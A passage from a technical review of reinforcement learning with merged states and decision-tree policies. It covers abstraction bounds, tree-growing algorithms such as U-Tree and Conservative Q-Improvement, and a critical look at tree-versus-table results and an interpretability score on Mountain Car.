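With γ = 0.99, Q-values can range from 0 to 100, but the bound is useless unless the Q-values of merged states are within 0.005 of each other. The bound doesn't apply to problems without discounting, such as the corridor.

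These are worst-case figures, and the loss in a real task may be far smaller. In experiments by Abel and colleagues in several simulated environments, merging similar states simplified the tasks with a limited loss of return. But the bound guarantees little for a typical small tree, because its leaves can cover states with very different values.

The bound for states with similar rewards and transitions is weaker still:

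2ε [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

Here |S| is the number of states before merging, and ε limits the differences in rewards and in transition probabilities. For a grid of 400 states, like the Mountain Car table above, with γ = 0.9, the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.000014. The bound loosens as the number of states grows, so it is least helpful for the large tables that most need simplifying. However, this condition is easier to check, because it depends only on what happens after one step and doesn't require the optimal Q-values.

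Grouping states by similarity is also difficult in practice because state 1 may be close to state 2, and state 2 close to state 3, while states 1 and 3 are too far apart to merge. Abel's thesis avoids this by dividing the Q-values into intervals of width d and merging states whose Q-values fall in the same interval for each action. This gives the same kind of bound, with d in place of ε. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* applies approximate merging to tasks with several agents.

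Rounding also limits how many groups an agent could ever need. Hutter proved that, for any task with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a grouping that costs at most ε′ in return and has no more than

( 3 / (ε′ (1 − γ)³) )^|A|

groups, where |A| is the number of actions. The limit is the same however many states the original task has. But with two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, it comes to nine million groups. Many tasks will need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't promise a tree that anyone could read.

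All groupings based on optimal Q-values have a more basic problem. An agent that already knew those values would not need to learn with merged states. Hutter raises this objection himself and answers that the theorem can still guide a search for good groupings, because it shows which properties of the merged states matter and which don't.

### Merged states and the Markov property

The Markov property turns out not to matter. A task is Markov if the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward, so the earlier history adds nothing. The usual proofs for Q-learning on a table assume this, but merging states often breaks it, because the history can contain clues about which of the merged states the agent is in.

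Hutter showed that if merged states have the same optimal Q-values, the best policy for the merged problem is still best for the original task. If the values differ by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², a bound that Abel and colleagues later proved by another method. Hutter's version also covers tasks that weren't Markov before merging.

His example has four states in two groups, and the actions make no difference. With γ = 0.5, the numbers for the first group are:

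| State | Reward | Next group | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/6 | First or second, equally likely | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | Always second | 2/3 |

Both states in the second group have a value of 4/3. State 00 is less likely to lead to the better group, but its higher reward makes up for this exactly:

1/6 + 0.5 × (½ × 2/3 + ½ × 4/3) = 2/3

0 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3

An agent can treat 00 and 10 as the same state when estimating its return, even though predicting the next group requires knowing which one it is in. A tree can therefore be a sound basis for choosing actions even if it describes poorly how the task works.

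Other guarantees are less likely to hold when states are merged. Some agents learn a model of the task, meaning its rewards and transition probabilities, and then plan with it. Proofs about these agents often assume that repeated samples from the same state are independent. Samples from the same leaf may not be independent, because earlier events affect which of the leaf's states the agent is in. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that guarantees for learning a model and for merging states do not automatically combine.

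If merged states have the same best action and exactly the same value for it, the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original task. Hutter could not prove that the loss stays small when those values are only nearly equal. A proof would be useful for trees because grouping states this way doesn't require the other actions to have similar values, which allows larger groups.

### Policies that never settle

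The convergence proof by Singh and colleagues requires a fixed exploration policy, but most agents change how they explore as they increasingly choose the actions that currently look best. When states share a leaf, this change can create a feedback loop.

Suppose the agent in the two-room example goes to the room it currently prefers, but chooses at random a tenth of the time. If it prefers B, it spends 95% of its time in B, where going to A is rewarded. The leaf's value for going to A rises until it exceeds the value for going to B, and the preference flips. The agent now spends most of its time in A, where going to B is rewarded, so the preference eventually flips back. A discount factor above zero wouldn't stop this, because both actions lead to the same leaf and so add the same future value. An agent with a table would learn to change rooms at every step.

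The tree in this example cannot represent a good policy, because its single leaf can hold only one preferred action. But the same feedback can occur in larger trees whenever changing the policy changes the mix of states in a leaf.

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* discusses this problem for linear function approximation, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. A tree with fixed splits is a simple case, with one adjustable number for each action in each leaf. Gordon had shown earlier that SARSA can switch between policies indefinitely. The paper proves that SARSA's values at least stay within a bounded region, provided the agent changes its policy only between episodes.

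The idea behind the proof is that each update moves the values, on average, towards a target that changes only when the policy does. The agent can switch between only finitely many policies, so all the targets lie within a bounded region, and the values cannot drift away from it forever. Gordon warned that the bound is so loose that it provides "little reason to believe" the learned values are useful.

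Q-learning's values stay bounded with a fixed tree and discounting, whereas with linear function approximation in general they can grow without limit. If no reward is larger than R in size and the leaf values start between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), each update mixes an old value from that range with a new estimate that is also within it, so the result stays in the range. The values can still oscillate within it.

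Oscillation also makes a tree harder to interpret, because the preferred action in a leaf may depend on when training stopped. The preferred action flipped late in training in two oblique trees from Custode and Iacca. Oscillation could be the cause, but ordinary noise would look the same if the actions had nearly equal values.

An agent can't detect a bad grouping only by checking whether its leaf values agree. As Hutter notes, the equations for the merged problem always have an exact solution, even if every state is in a single leaf. In the task that starts in s0, the values 0.5 and 1.5 fit the merged problem exactly. The agent can detect the error only if it tracks what happens in s1 and s2 separately.

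Singh and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses this kind of information. It measures how well the shared values fit each state and adjusts the groups to reduce the error. They tested it on randomly generated problems with 20 states, where the agent chose no actions and only estimated values. The error fell as the algorithm adjusted the groups, and the final error was smaller with more groups.

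## Growing a tree while the agent learns

To merge states safely, an agent needs to know which ones have similar values, but it finds this out only by learning. So it can start with a single leaf that covers every state. As it learns, it keeps statistics on how the states in a leaf would differ if a split separated them, and it makes the split once the difference is large enough.

Early methods split a leaf when its states have different values. A 2019 method splits a leaf only when the best action seems to differ between its states, which gives much smaller trees but has its own risk.

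### Splitting where values differ

*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) introduced the G algorithm for tasks whose states are lists of yes-or-no variables. The tree starts as a single leaf, with one set of Q-values for the whole task. For each variable, the agent records the rewards that follow when the variable is on and when it is off. If a t-test finds that the two averages differ by more than chance would likely explain, the agent splits the leaf on that variable. The new leaves then collect their own statistics and can split in the same way.

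Kaelbling (1996) reports in *Decision Trees* that the G algorithm learned very small trees even when an overwhelming number of variables were irrelevant. It also did better than Q-learning with a neural network in a simple video game. In one of Chapman and Kaelbling's tasks, G reliably found the best policy, while the network failed in every run, whatever settings they tried. They attributed an earlier success of neural networks to the task being linear, which meant a weighted sum of the inputs was enough to solve it. The networks they tested date from 1991, so the comparison is weak evidence about modern ones.

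The G algorithm can't find variables that matter only in combination. Suppose a machine has two switches, and pulling its lever gives a reward of 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Walking away always gives 0.4. If all four combinations of the switches are equally common, pulling the lever gives 0.5 on average whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second. The tree therefore never makes its first split, and the agent always pulls the lever and averages 0.5. With a tree that tested both switches, it would average 0.7.

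An agent can solve this problem by looking more than one split ahead. In 1996, McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, presented U-Tree, which can test combinations of variables and can also test what the agent observed a few steps earlier. McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, gives the full procedure:

1. After each move, the agent stores the action, the reward and the new observation in the leaf where they belong.
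2. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities of each leaf from these stored experiences, and uses them to update the Q-values of all the leaves.
3. At regular intervals, it grows temporary branches below the leaves, called the fringe, and sorts the stored experiences into them.
4. It estimates a return for each experience by adding the reward to the discounted value of the next leaf. If the returns in a fringe node have a significantly different distribution from those in the leaf above, the split becomes permanent.

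The last step uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not just averages. If one group of returns is always 5 and another is half 0 and half 10, both average 5, so a t-test finds no difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group that lies below each value and takes the largest difference, which here is 0.5.

Storing raw experiences uses memory, but it lets the agent sort old experiences into new leaves and calculate the leaves' initial Q-values from them. The agent also compares returns only for the actions it currently prefers. This comes close to requiring that merged states share their best action and its value, a condition that is enough for planning to find an optimal policy.

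McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent steers but doesn't control its speed. It loses 10 points for scraping past a slower truck and 1 point for each step in which a faster truck honks behind it. Otherwise it earns 0.1. The agent can look at only one place at a time, so it has to remember what it saw elsewhere. Each observation has eight variables, including the distance and colour of the object the agent is looking at, and there are over 2,500 possible observations. A table covering every sequence of three observations would need about 2,500³ states, or nearly 16 billion. U-Tree needed 143 leaves, and its policy drove better than one that an expert had written by hand in two hours.

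This is strong evidence that a tree can make a huge state space small enough to learn in, but it doesn't show that people can read the tree. McCallum wanted the agent to learn faster, and a tree with 143 leaves and five actions still contains 715 Q-values.

Uther and Veloso adapted U-Tree to continuous variables in *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning* (1998). U-Tree grows a branch for each value of a variable, which is impossible when a variable such as speed has infinitely many values. Continuous U-Tree sorts the stored experiences by speed and looks for the threshold that best separates high returns from low ones.

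In *Decision Tree Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Pyeatt and Howe based splits on evidence that takes less memory to store. Each leaf keeps a history of recent changes to its Q-values, and the agent splits the leaf when the history looks like a mixture of two distributions. The idea is that if a leaf's states have different values, its Q-values never settle, because some experiences keep raising them while others lower them. In the corridor leaf that covers cells 1 to 6, two moves in three lowered the value for going right and the third raised it again. The decreases and increases came from different cells, so a split could separate them.

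Pyeatt and Howe compared their trees with table lookup and a neural network on Mountain Car, pole balancing and a simulated racing car. They found that trees could learn better than the network and could solve large problems for which a table was infeasible. But if a table fits in memory and the agent has time to visit every entry, a tree has no obvious way to earn more reward, because the table avoids the errors that merging states can cause.

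### Splitting only when the policy would improve

A tree that represents values accurately can be far larger than one that only has to choose the right actions. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits a leaf only when doing so should increase the return. Saulières includes it among the ten works that learn a decision tree directly.

The tree starts as a single leaf, and each leaf keeps a list of candidate splits, with a few thresholds for each variable. For both sides of every candidate, the agent tracks the Q-values and how often it visits that side. After each move, it does the following:

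1. It updates the Q-values of the current leaf with the usual Q-learning rule.
2. It updates the visit frequencies, which are running averages that give recent visits more weight.
3. It updates the Q-values on the matching side of each candidate split.
4. It calculates the gain from each candidate and compares the largest gain with a threshold, h.
5. If the gain is above h, it makes the split and resets h to its starting value. Otherwise it multiplies h by 0.9999.

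The gain is

V × [ v₁ (best Q-value on side 1 − Q) + v₂ (best Q-value on side 2 − Q) ]

Here Q is the leaf's own Q-value, v₁ and v₂ are the visit frequencies of the two sides, and V measures how often the agent reaches the leaf. A large improvement in a rarely visited leaf may therefore count for less than a small improvement in a frequently visited one.

The falling threshold makes the agent take the most valuable splits first. Resetting it after each split gives the agent time to learn the new leaves' Q-values, which are unreliable at first.

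The corridor shows why this rule produces small trees. Suppose the tree has one leaf and the robot visits all nine cells equally often. One move to the right in nine reaches the charger (from cell 6), and so does one move to the left in nine (from cell 8). Both actions then have a value of −9, because each step costs 1 and has a one-in-nine chance of ending the episode. These are the values on each side of three candidate splits:

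| Split | If true: left, right | If false: left, right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number below 7 | −10, −8.5 | −7, −10 | 1 |
| Cell number below 6 | −10, −10 | −7.75, −7.75 | 0 |
| Light on | −9, −9 | −9, −9 | 0 |

The first split gains 0.5 in six out of nine cells and 2 in the other three, for an average gain of 1. All other thresholds leave cells 6 and 8 on the same side and gain nothing.

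This isn't a coincidence. The leaf's value for an action is an average of its values on the two sides. If the same action is best on both sides, averaging the two best values just gives back the leaf's best value, so the gain is zero. Only a split that separates states with different preferred actions has a positive gain. (This assumes that the agent tries each action in the same mixture of states.)

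The tree therefore stops growing after its first split, but a method that splits on differences in value would continue. In the leaf for cells 1 to 6, going right ends the episode only from cell 6, so the method would separate that cell. Cell 5 would then differ from cells 1 to 4 because it leads to the new leaf, and so on. With enough data, the tree would end up with nine leaves and the same policy, but it would also show the distances that the two-leaf tree leaves out.

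### The RobotNav results

Roth and colleagues compared their method with a later version of Pyeatt's, which they considered the best existing way to learn a decision tree by reinforcement learning. In their test environment, RobotNav, a robot moves around obstacles to reach a goal. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and they then measured its average reward per episode over another 50,000. They tuned their own method once for reward and once for small trees. The results are averages over ten trials:

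| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

These counts include inner nodes, so a tree with 7 nodes has three splits and four leaves, and one with 194 nodes has about 97 leaves.

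One failed trial out of ten pulled down the average for the size-tuned trees. The other nine trials averaged −18.825, almost as good as the trees with 20 nodes. Given the overall average, the failed trial must have scored about −102.6. Pyeatt's method was much less reliable, with trials scoring between −182.57 and −19.58. Its best tree was nearly as good as the small ones but had about ten times as many nodes as the reward-tuned trees.

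Roth and colleagues also made Pyeatt's method grow smaller trees by requiring 50,000 entries in a leaf's history before a split, instead of 5,000. The trees shrank to 19 and 21 nodes, and their average rewards fell to −102.62 and −102.59. The one failed trial above had almost exactly the same score, so the robot may get this score when it settles into a particular bad policy.

Roth and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of the splits. Pyeatt's method splits a leaf to represent its Q-values more accurately, even if the robot would act the same way afterwards. When it can make only a few splits, it may use them on distinctions that don't change any action.

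The node counts depend heavily on the settings. If each new leaf starts with an empty history, an agent that needs 5,000 entries per split can make at most 100 splits in 500,000 steps, for a total of 201 nodes. The average tree had 194.2, so Pyeatt's method must have split nearly every time it was allowed to, and its statistical test prevented very few splits. With 50,000 entries per split, the maximum is ten splits, or 21 nodes, which again matches the result.

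Something similar happened with the 7-node trees. Their threshold started at 10 million and took about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If typical gains were around 1, the agent had time for exactly three splits. All ten trees had 7 nodes, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the task could use only three splits. Roth and colleagues found that reward collapsed when the starting threshold went above 100 million, which they attributed to the agent not having time to make enough splits.

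The quality of the splits is therefore better evidence than their number. Three splits by the new method nearly always produced a good policy, while nine or ten by Pyeatt's method did not. Late splits probably don't explain the larger trees' failure, since the third split in the successful small trees also came near the end of training.

The comparison has other limits. Roth and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for Pyeatt's method in a grid search and 960 for their own, which has an additional setting to tune. They reported detailed results for only one environment, although they mentioned that preliminary experiments in other environments showed the same pattern. They didn't test a Q-table or a neural network, so the results can't show how much reward an agent loses by using a small tree instead of a table.

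They also did not test whether people could read the trees. They assumed that smaller trees are easier to interpret, citing work in which chess experts struggled to follow a complex decision tree and psychological research showing that people prefer simpler explanations. The assumption is reasonable when comparing 7 nodes with 194, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding it better.

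### When the policy test misses a useful split

Splitting a leaf only to improve the policy can also go wrong, because a split can be useful without changing any action in the leaf itself. In the two-step task that starts in s0, the agent misses the reward of 10 if s1 and s2 share a leaf. Separating them would fix this.

Conservative Q-Improvement gives that split a gain of zero. If the agent is in s1 in a share p of its visits to the leaf, the leaf's value for a is 10p. After the split, a would be worth 10 in s1 and 0 in s2, so the gain is

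p (10 − 10p) + (1 − p)(0 − 10p) = 0

Action a is best in both states, so splitting the leaf would not change the choice of action there. The split helps one step earlier, in s0, where it would let the agent learn that going up is better. U-Tree would find this split easily, because returns of 10 and 0 have clearly different distributions.

In practice, an agent that uses Conservative Q-Improvement might still separate s1 from s2 by luck, because the threshold for splitting keeps falling and small errors in the estimated gains will eventually exceed it.

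The pseudocode that Roth and colleagues published can also produce lucky splits in another way. It calculates the gain relative to the leaf's value for the action the agent has just taken, not for its best action. After a random exploratory move, that value can be much lower than the best one, so every candidate split seems to bring a gain, even a split on the corridor light. If their program worked this way, some splits in the RobotNav trees may not have improved the policy.

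### Early splits are hard to undo

All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the split that looks best at the moment and never reconsider it. The first splits affect every state below them, yet the agent chooses them when it has the least experience. Its early Q-values can be badly wrong, and a difference between two groups of states may disappear once the agent learns to act better.

If the corridor robot happens to split on the light first, each side still needs the threshold at 7, so the tree ends up with three splits and four leaves instead of one split and two leaves. The policy is perfect, but a reader who starts at the top would think the light was the most important variable. Custode and Iacca collapse splits whose two leaves have the same action, but that wouldn't help here because the two leaves below each threshold have different actions.

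Such mistakes become more likely as the number of candidate splits grows, since the agent has to test every variable in every leaf. If it tests 100 irrelevant variables at a significance level of 1%, it should expect one of them to pass by chance. Repeating the tests during training gives irrelevant variables more chances to pass. A split on an irrelevant variable stays in the tree permanently, which is a serious problem for the claim that trees keep only the variables that matter.

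Testing combinations makes the number of candidates grow much faster. With |D| variables, h steps of memory and combinations of up to z tests, McCallum's simplest version of the fringe has

( h (|D| + 1) )ᶻ

possible expansions below each leaf. The added 1 is for the agent's previous action. With the eight variables of the driving task and h = 3, this gives 27 expansions for single tests, 729 for pairs and 19,683 for combinations of three. McCallum reduced the number by skipping leaves with few experiences or little variation in their returns, which is unlikely to lose much. He also fixed the order in which variables could appear within a combination. This saved a lot of computation, but he warned that it strongly biases the order of the splits. A reader therefore can't assume that a variable near the top of such a tree matters more than one further down.

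One remedy is to rebuild the tree when the evidence changes. *Generalized Model Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Factored Domains* (Hester and Stone, 2009) describes an agent that checks after each new experience whether the best split at any node has changed, and if so, rebuilds the tree from that node down. The agent earned more reward than five other algorithms in most episodes across three tasks.

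However, their trees predict how the task works, not what the agent should do. Each state variable has a tree that predicts how it will change, another tree predicts the reward, and the agent calculates its policy from these predictions. A tree might show, for example, that moving up never changes the robot's horizontal position, which is useful but doesn't tell a reader what the policy is. These trees are easier to rebuild, because an observed move stays valid when the agent's policy changes, while a Q-value recorded early in training may soon be out of date.

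Some methods don't grow the tree at all. Custode and Iacca's evolutionary search compares whole trees, so it can replace a bad first split. SYMPOL, described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), starts with a full tree of a chosen depth and adjusts all its splits together by policy gradient, which changes the parameters to increase the return. The first split can therefore keep changing throughout training. Policy gradient is difficult to use with ordinary splits because a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the action, so it doesn't show which direction is better. SYMPOL uses hard yes-or-no splits when the agent acts but treats them as smooth when it calculates the adjustments.

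After training, SYMPOL removes branches that earlier splits have made redundant. The designer still has to choose the depth in advance, and each extra level doubles the number of leaves in a full tree. At depth 7, a full tree has 128 leaves, nearly as many as McCallum's driving tree, so its readability depends on how much SYMPOL prunes.

### Trees that can also shrink

Several recent methods still grow a tree from a single leaf but try to make better choices about when and where to split. In *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent starts with one group that covers the full range of every variable and divides the ranges as it learns. Unlike a uniform grid, it can divide one variable more or less finely depending on the value of another.

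*Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) deals with the unreliability of early Q-values. Early in training, the agent looks for leaves where the size of the Q-learning correction varies a lot, because this is a better sign of mixed states than the values themselves. Once the values are more accurate, it also considers how much they vary within a leaf. The method is for tasks in which an action includes a number, such as how far to move.

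Splitting too early leaves the agent with little data for each leaf, while splitting too late wastes experience on groups that are too coarse. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proposes refining the groups once the remaining learning error is about as large as the error caused by merging states, because further practice with the same groups then helps less and less. This rule bases the timing on the two errors, whereas in Conservative Q-Improvement the designer has to choose how fast the threshold falls. Rosas tested the idea on small tasks that fit in a table, using soft groups instead of trees, and the agents performed nearly optimally even after discarding much of the information about states and actions.

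None of these changes lets a tree merge leaves that it has already separated. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) does allow merging. It aims to maximise the expected return minus a penalty for each leaf, so a split helps only if it raises the expected return by more than the added penalty. Roth and colleagues had suggested both ideas as future work.

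The agent estimates Q-values for each current leaf, for the smaller leaves it would get by splitting, and for the larger leaf it would get by merging neighbours. It splits or merges leaves based on the differences between these estimates. The tree changes much more slowly than the policy, so the agent has time to learn how to act with one set of leaves before the next change.

Guan and colleagues also proved a bound that separates two kinds of damage from merging. For a fixed tree, the leaf values differ from the optimal state values by at most

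(2ε + δ) / (1 − γ)

The first term, ε, is half the largest difference between the optimal values of two states in the same leaf. The second, δ, measures what the agent loses in one step because the states in a leaf have to share their choice of action.

Each term corresponds to a different failure. States s1 and s2 have the same best action but optimal values of 10 and 0, so merging them makes ε large and adds nothing to δ. In the two-room example, where the agent earns a reward for changing rooms, both rooms have the same optimal value but need different actions. Merging them leaves ε at zero, but δ is 0.5 if the agent spends equal time in each. Pyeatt's method and U-Tree mainly test for the first failure, and Conservative Q-Improvement tests for the second.

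Guan and colleagues report large reductions in the number of states and faster learning than with standard methods that don't merge states. But their trees have two limitations for a reader. Each leaf holds a probability for each action instead of a single choice, so the same state can lead to different actions. The trees are also quadtrees, which divide a square region into four equal quarters. The agent can decide where it needs more detail, but it can't place a boundary at an arbitrary threshold, such as the pole angle of 0.022 radians in the small CartPole tree. A boundary may therefore lie halfway across a region only because the quadtree allowed no other position.

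## A SARSA table compared with decision trees on Mountain Car

Custode and Iacca avoid greedy splitting by evolving whole trees. They tested this method on three tasks but compared the trees with a table only on Mountain Car.

In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the top of the right-hand hill or after 200 steps. An average score of −106 means the car takes about 106 steps to reach the top, and −200 means it never reaches the top. An agent solves the task if it averages −110 or better over 100 episodes.

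### How the trees evolve

The search uses grammatical evolution, which stores each tree as a list of integers. A grammar sets out the choices involved in writing a tree, such as which variable to test, and each integer settles one choice. If there are n options, numbered from 0, the program divides the integer by n and takes the option that matches the remainder. Suppose the next five integers in the list are 7, 12, 42, 30 and 8:

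| Choice | Options | Integer | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Position, speed | 7 | 1 | Speed |
| Comparison | Less than, greater than | 12 | 0 | Less than |
| Threshold | 28 speeds from −0.07 to 0.065 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| If true | Leaf, another split | 30 | 0 | Leaf |
| If false | Leaf, another split | 8 | 0 | Leaf |

These choices make a complete tree, which tests whether the speed is below 0 and has a leaf on each side. If the fourth integer had been odd, a second split would have replaced one of the leaves. The program ignores any remaining integers.

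For axis-aligned trees on Mountain Car, the search works as follows:

1. The program creates 200 lists of 1,024 random integers and turns each list into a tree.
2. It gives every action in every leaf a random Q-value between −1 and 1.
3. Each tree drives the car for ten episodes while Q-learning updates the values in its leaves. The average return is the tree's fitness.
4. The program repeatedly picks two trees at random and copies the fitter one. It then changes each integer in the copy with a probability of 5%.
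5. The new trees go through steps 2 and 3, and each one replaces its parent only if it is fitter.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for 1,000 generations.

New trees don't inherit any learned Q-values, so only the integers that define the splits pass from one generation to the next.

The search can split only at thresholds the designers listed in the grammar. For Mountain Car, these are 36 positions, 0.05 apart, and 28 speeds, 0.005 apart. Every axis-aligned tree therefore merges cells of a 36-by-28 grid. The search selects which of the grid's boundaries to keep, but people chose the grid, as they do for a Q-table.

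After the search, the program cleans up the best tree by deleting nodes that no state reaches in 100 test episodes and collapsing splits whose two leaves have the same action. On CartPole, Custode and Iacca applied this clean-up to another team's tree and removed three of its six splits without lowering its perfect score of 500. They report no similar clean-up of the SARSA table.

The clean-up can delete branches the agent needs, and it can also leave unnecessary splits. If the agent needs a branch in only one episode in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the branch won't come up in the 100 test episodes and the program will delete it. The best axis-aligned tree for Mountain Car has a branch that tests whether the position is above −0.45 and, if so, whether it is below −0.4. The car accelerates to the right everywhere below −0.4 on this branch, so removing the split at −0.45 would reduce the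 tree from six splits to five without changing the policy. The clean-up doesn't remove it because one side of the split is a leaf and the other is a further split.

### How much Q-learning adds

On Mountain Car, Q-learning has few steps to learn from. With the learning rate of 0.001 and discount factor of 0.9, each update at first changes a value by less than 0.003. The best two of three random starting values are 0.5 apart on average, so changing the preferred action in a typical leaf takes at least 170 updates. Ten episodes contain at most 2,000 steps, spread across all the leaves. Q-learning may change the action in a frequently visited leaf, but many leaves probably keep the action that started with the highest value.

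Custode and Iacca considered the task simple and chose ten episodes to take advantage of the random starting values. Evolution then keeps the trees that happened to start with good values.

To find out what Q-learning contributes, they repeated the search without it and let the grammar choose the action in each leaf. These are the averages over ten runs of each kind:

| Task and type of tree | Score with Q-learning | Runs that solved the task | Score without Q-learning | Runs that solved the task |
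|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, axis-aligned | −108.16 | 7 | −112.67 | 5 |
| Mountain Car, oblique | −110.31 | 5 | −108.35 | 8 |
| CartPole, axis-aligned | 497.34 | 10 | 470.94 | 5 |
| CartPole, oblique | 495.66 | 9 | 497.73 | 10 |
| Lunar Lander, oblique | 246.05 | 10 | 147.20 | 6 |

The average of −110.31 comes from Custode's thesis. For the two trees whose preferred action flipped late in training, it uses the scores they got after the researchers undid the flip. With their actual scores of −200, the average is −128.30 and only four runs solved the task.

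Q-learning had a statistically significant effect for axis-aligned trees on CartPole (p = 0.009) and for Lunar Lander (p = 0.017), but not on Mountain Car. Ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect there, and Custode suggests that more episodes per tree might change the result. The Mountain Car experiment is weak evidence on whether an agent can learn well when many states share their values, because evolution could do about as well without learning in the leaves.

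Lunar Lander is better evidence. Each tree started with all its Q-values at zero and trained for up to 1,000 episodes, so the agent had to learn which action to take in each leaf. All ten runs solved the task. However, Custode and Iacca used oblique trees here because they found no settings that gave satisfactory results with axis-aligned ones. They also didn't compare the oblique trees with a table.

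### What the complexity score counts

The claim that the trees are easier to interpret depends on the complexity score, M:

M = −0.2 + 0.2l + 0.5n₁ + 3.4n₂ + 4.5n₃

The four terms count parts of the policy when someone writes it out as a formula or a short program:

- l is its size, which is the total number of variables, constants and operations.
- n₁ is the number of operations.
- n₂ is the number of operations that are not arithmetic, such as a sine or a square root.
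- n₃ is the number of times such operations occur directly inside one another, as in the sine of a square root.

A higher score means the policy should be harder to interpret. The −0.2 cancels the size of a single constant, so an agent that always takes the same action has an M of 0.

Custode and Iacca don't explain how they apply these counts to a tree, but their scores make it possible to work this out. Every M they report for their own axis-aligned trees is a multiple of 17.8, and the two-split CartPole tree scores exactly twice that. This count for one split fits:

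| What one split adds | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size: an if-test, a comparison, a variable, a threshold and one more leaf | 5 | 1.0 |
| Operations: the if-test and the comparison | 2 | 1.0 |
| Operations that are not arithmetic: the same two | 2 | 6.8 |
| Such operations inside one another | 2 | 9.0 |
| Total | | 17.8 |

The same method gives 24.1 for the CartPole tree with a single oblique split, matching the reported score. The extra multiplications and additions in its weighted sum account for only 6.3 points, so one oblique split scores better than two axis-aligned ones.

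The weights come from a survey about mathematical formulas. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues ran it for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) because they wanted a measure of readability that a program could use when searching for formulas to fit data. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables and asked each respondent eight multiple-choice questions. Four questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output. One gave values for x₁ and x₂ and asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14). The other four asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

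The survey drew 334 responses from university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by the four counts above and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each one, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and then fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

79.1 − 0.2l − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

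This formula explained about 55% of the variation in data held back from the fitting, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. Unlike most complexity measures, it has some basis in what people can do. Custode and Iacca reversed its signs and changed the constant to get M.

But nobody in the survey read a decision tree or a table. The non-arithmetic operations in the survey were ones like sines, cosines and roots, whereas those in a tree are comparisons and if-tests. Comparisons and if-tests account for 15.8 of the 17.8 points for each split. Applying M to a tree therefore assumes that "if the speed is below 0" is as hard to understand as a sine inside a cosine, which seems unlikely.

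The scores are also far outside the range of the survey. Virgolin and colleagues' formula predicts a percentage equal to 78.9 − M. The best axis-aligned tree for Mountain Car would get −27.9% and the SARSA table −302.6%. The formula gives a negative percentage for any axis-aligned tree with more than four splits. At these sizes, M is a weighted count of parts, and we can't use the survey to check whether the weights are right.

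### The Mountain Car scores

The comparison includes more than one table and some trees. Custode and Iacca also looked at a short mathematical formula from a user named Zhiqing Xiao and at another team's tree, whose splits test nonlinear formulas. These are the main results, along with the smallest oblique tree that solved the task:

| Policy | M | Average score | Solves the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
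| SARSA table | 381.5 | −105.99 | Yes |
| Axis-aligned tree, six splits | 106.8 | −101.72 | Yes |
| Axis-aligned tree, two splits | 35.6 | −116.68 | No |
| Oblique tree, two splits | 46.8 | −106.02 | Yes |
| Oblique tree, one split | 23.4 | −106.50 | Yes |
| Oblique tree reduced to one leaf | 0 | −200.00 | No |
| Mathematical formula | 54.7 | −102.61 | Yes |
| Tree with two nonlinear splits | 66.8 | −128.87 | No |

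The best axis-aligned tree has less than a third of the table's M and gets the car up the hill about four steps sooner. Two of the ten runs got exactly this score, with the same variation between episodes, so they probably found the same policy. The oblique trees are even smaller and about as fast as the table. The best one is 0.03 steps slower than the table, far less than the uncertainty of about 1.5 steps in its average.

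A small tree can therefore match or beat this table. But the tree that scored −101.72 is the best of ten, and Custode and Iacca picked it by its test score. Only four of the ten axis-aligned runs beat the table, and none of the oblique runs did. The average axis-aligned tree needed 108.16 steps, about two more than the table. The comparison includes only one table, and we don't know how much its score would vary with retraining.

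The trees may also have had far more training than the table. A full run of the search covers two million episodes, although it can find a good tree long before the end. OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a public wiki page that lists solutions to standard tasks, gives 1,000 to 1,200 episodes for the table. The entry under Custode's username gives 10, which is how many episodes a single tree trains for, followed by 1,150 in brackets. The page doesn't explain the second figure, which may be the number of episodes before the search first found a solution.

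A low M doesn't by itself make an agent useful. The tree that scored 0 is one of the two whose preferred action flipped. After the flip, the car took the same action in every state it reached, so the clean-up reduced the tree to a single leaf. By this measure, the tree is the most interpretable agent in the comparison, but it never gets the car out of the valley.
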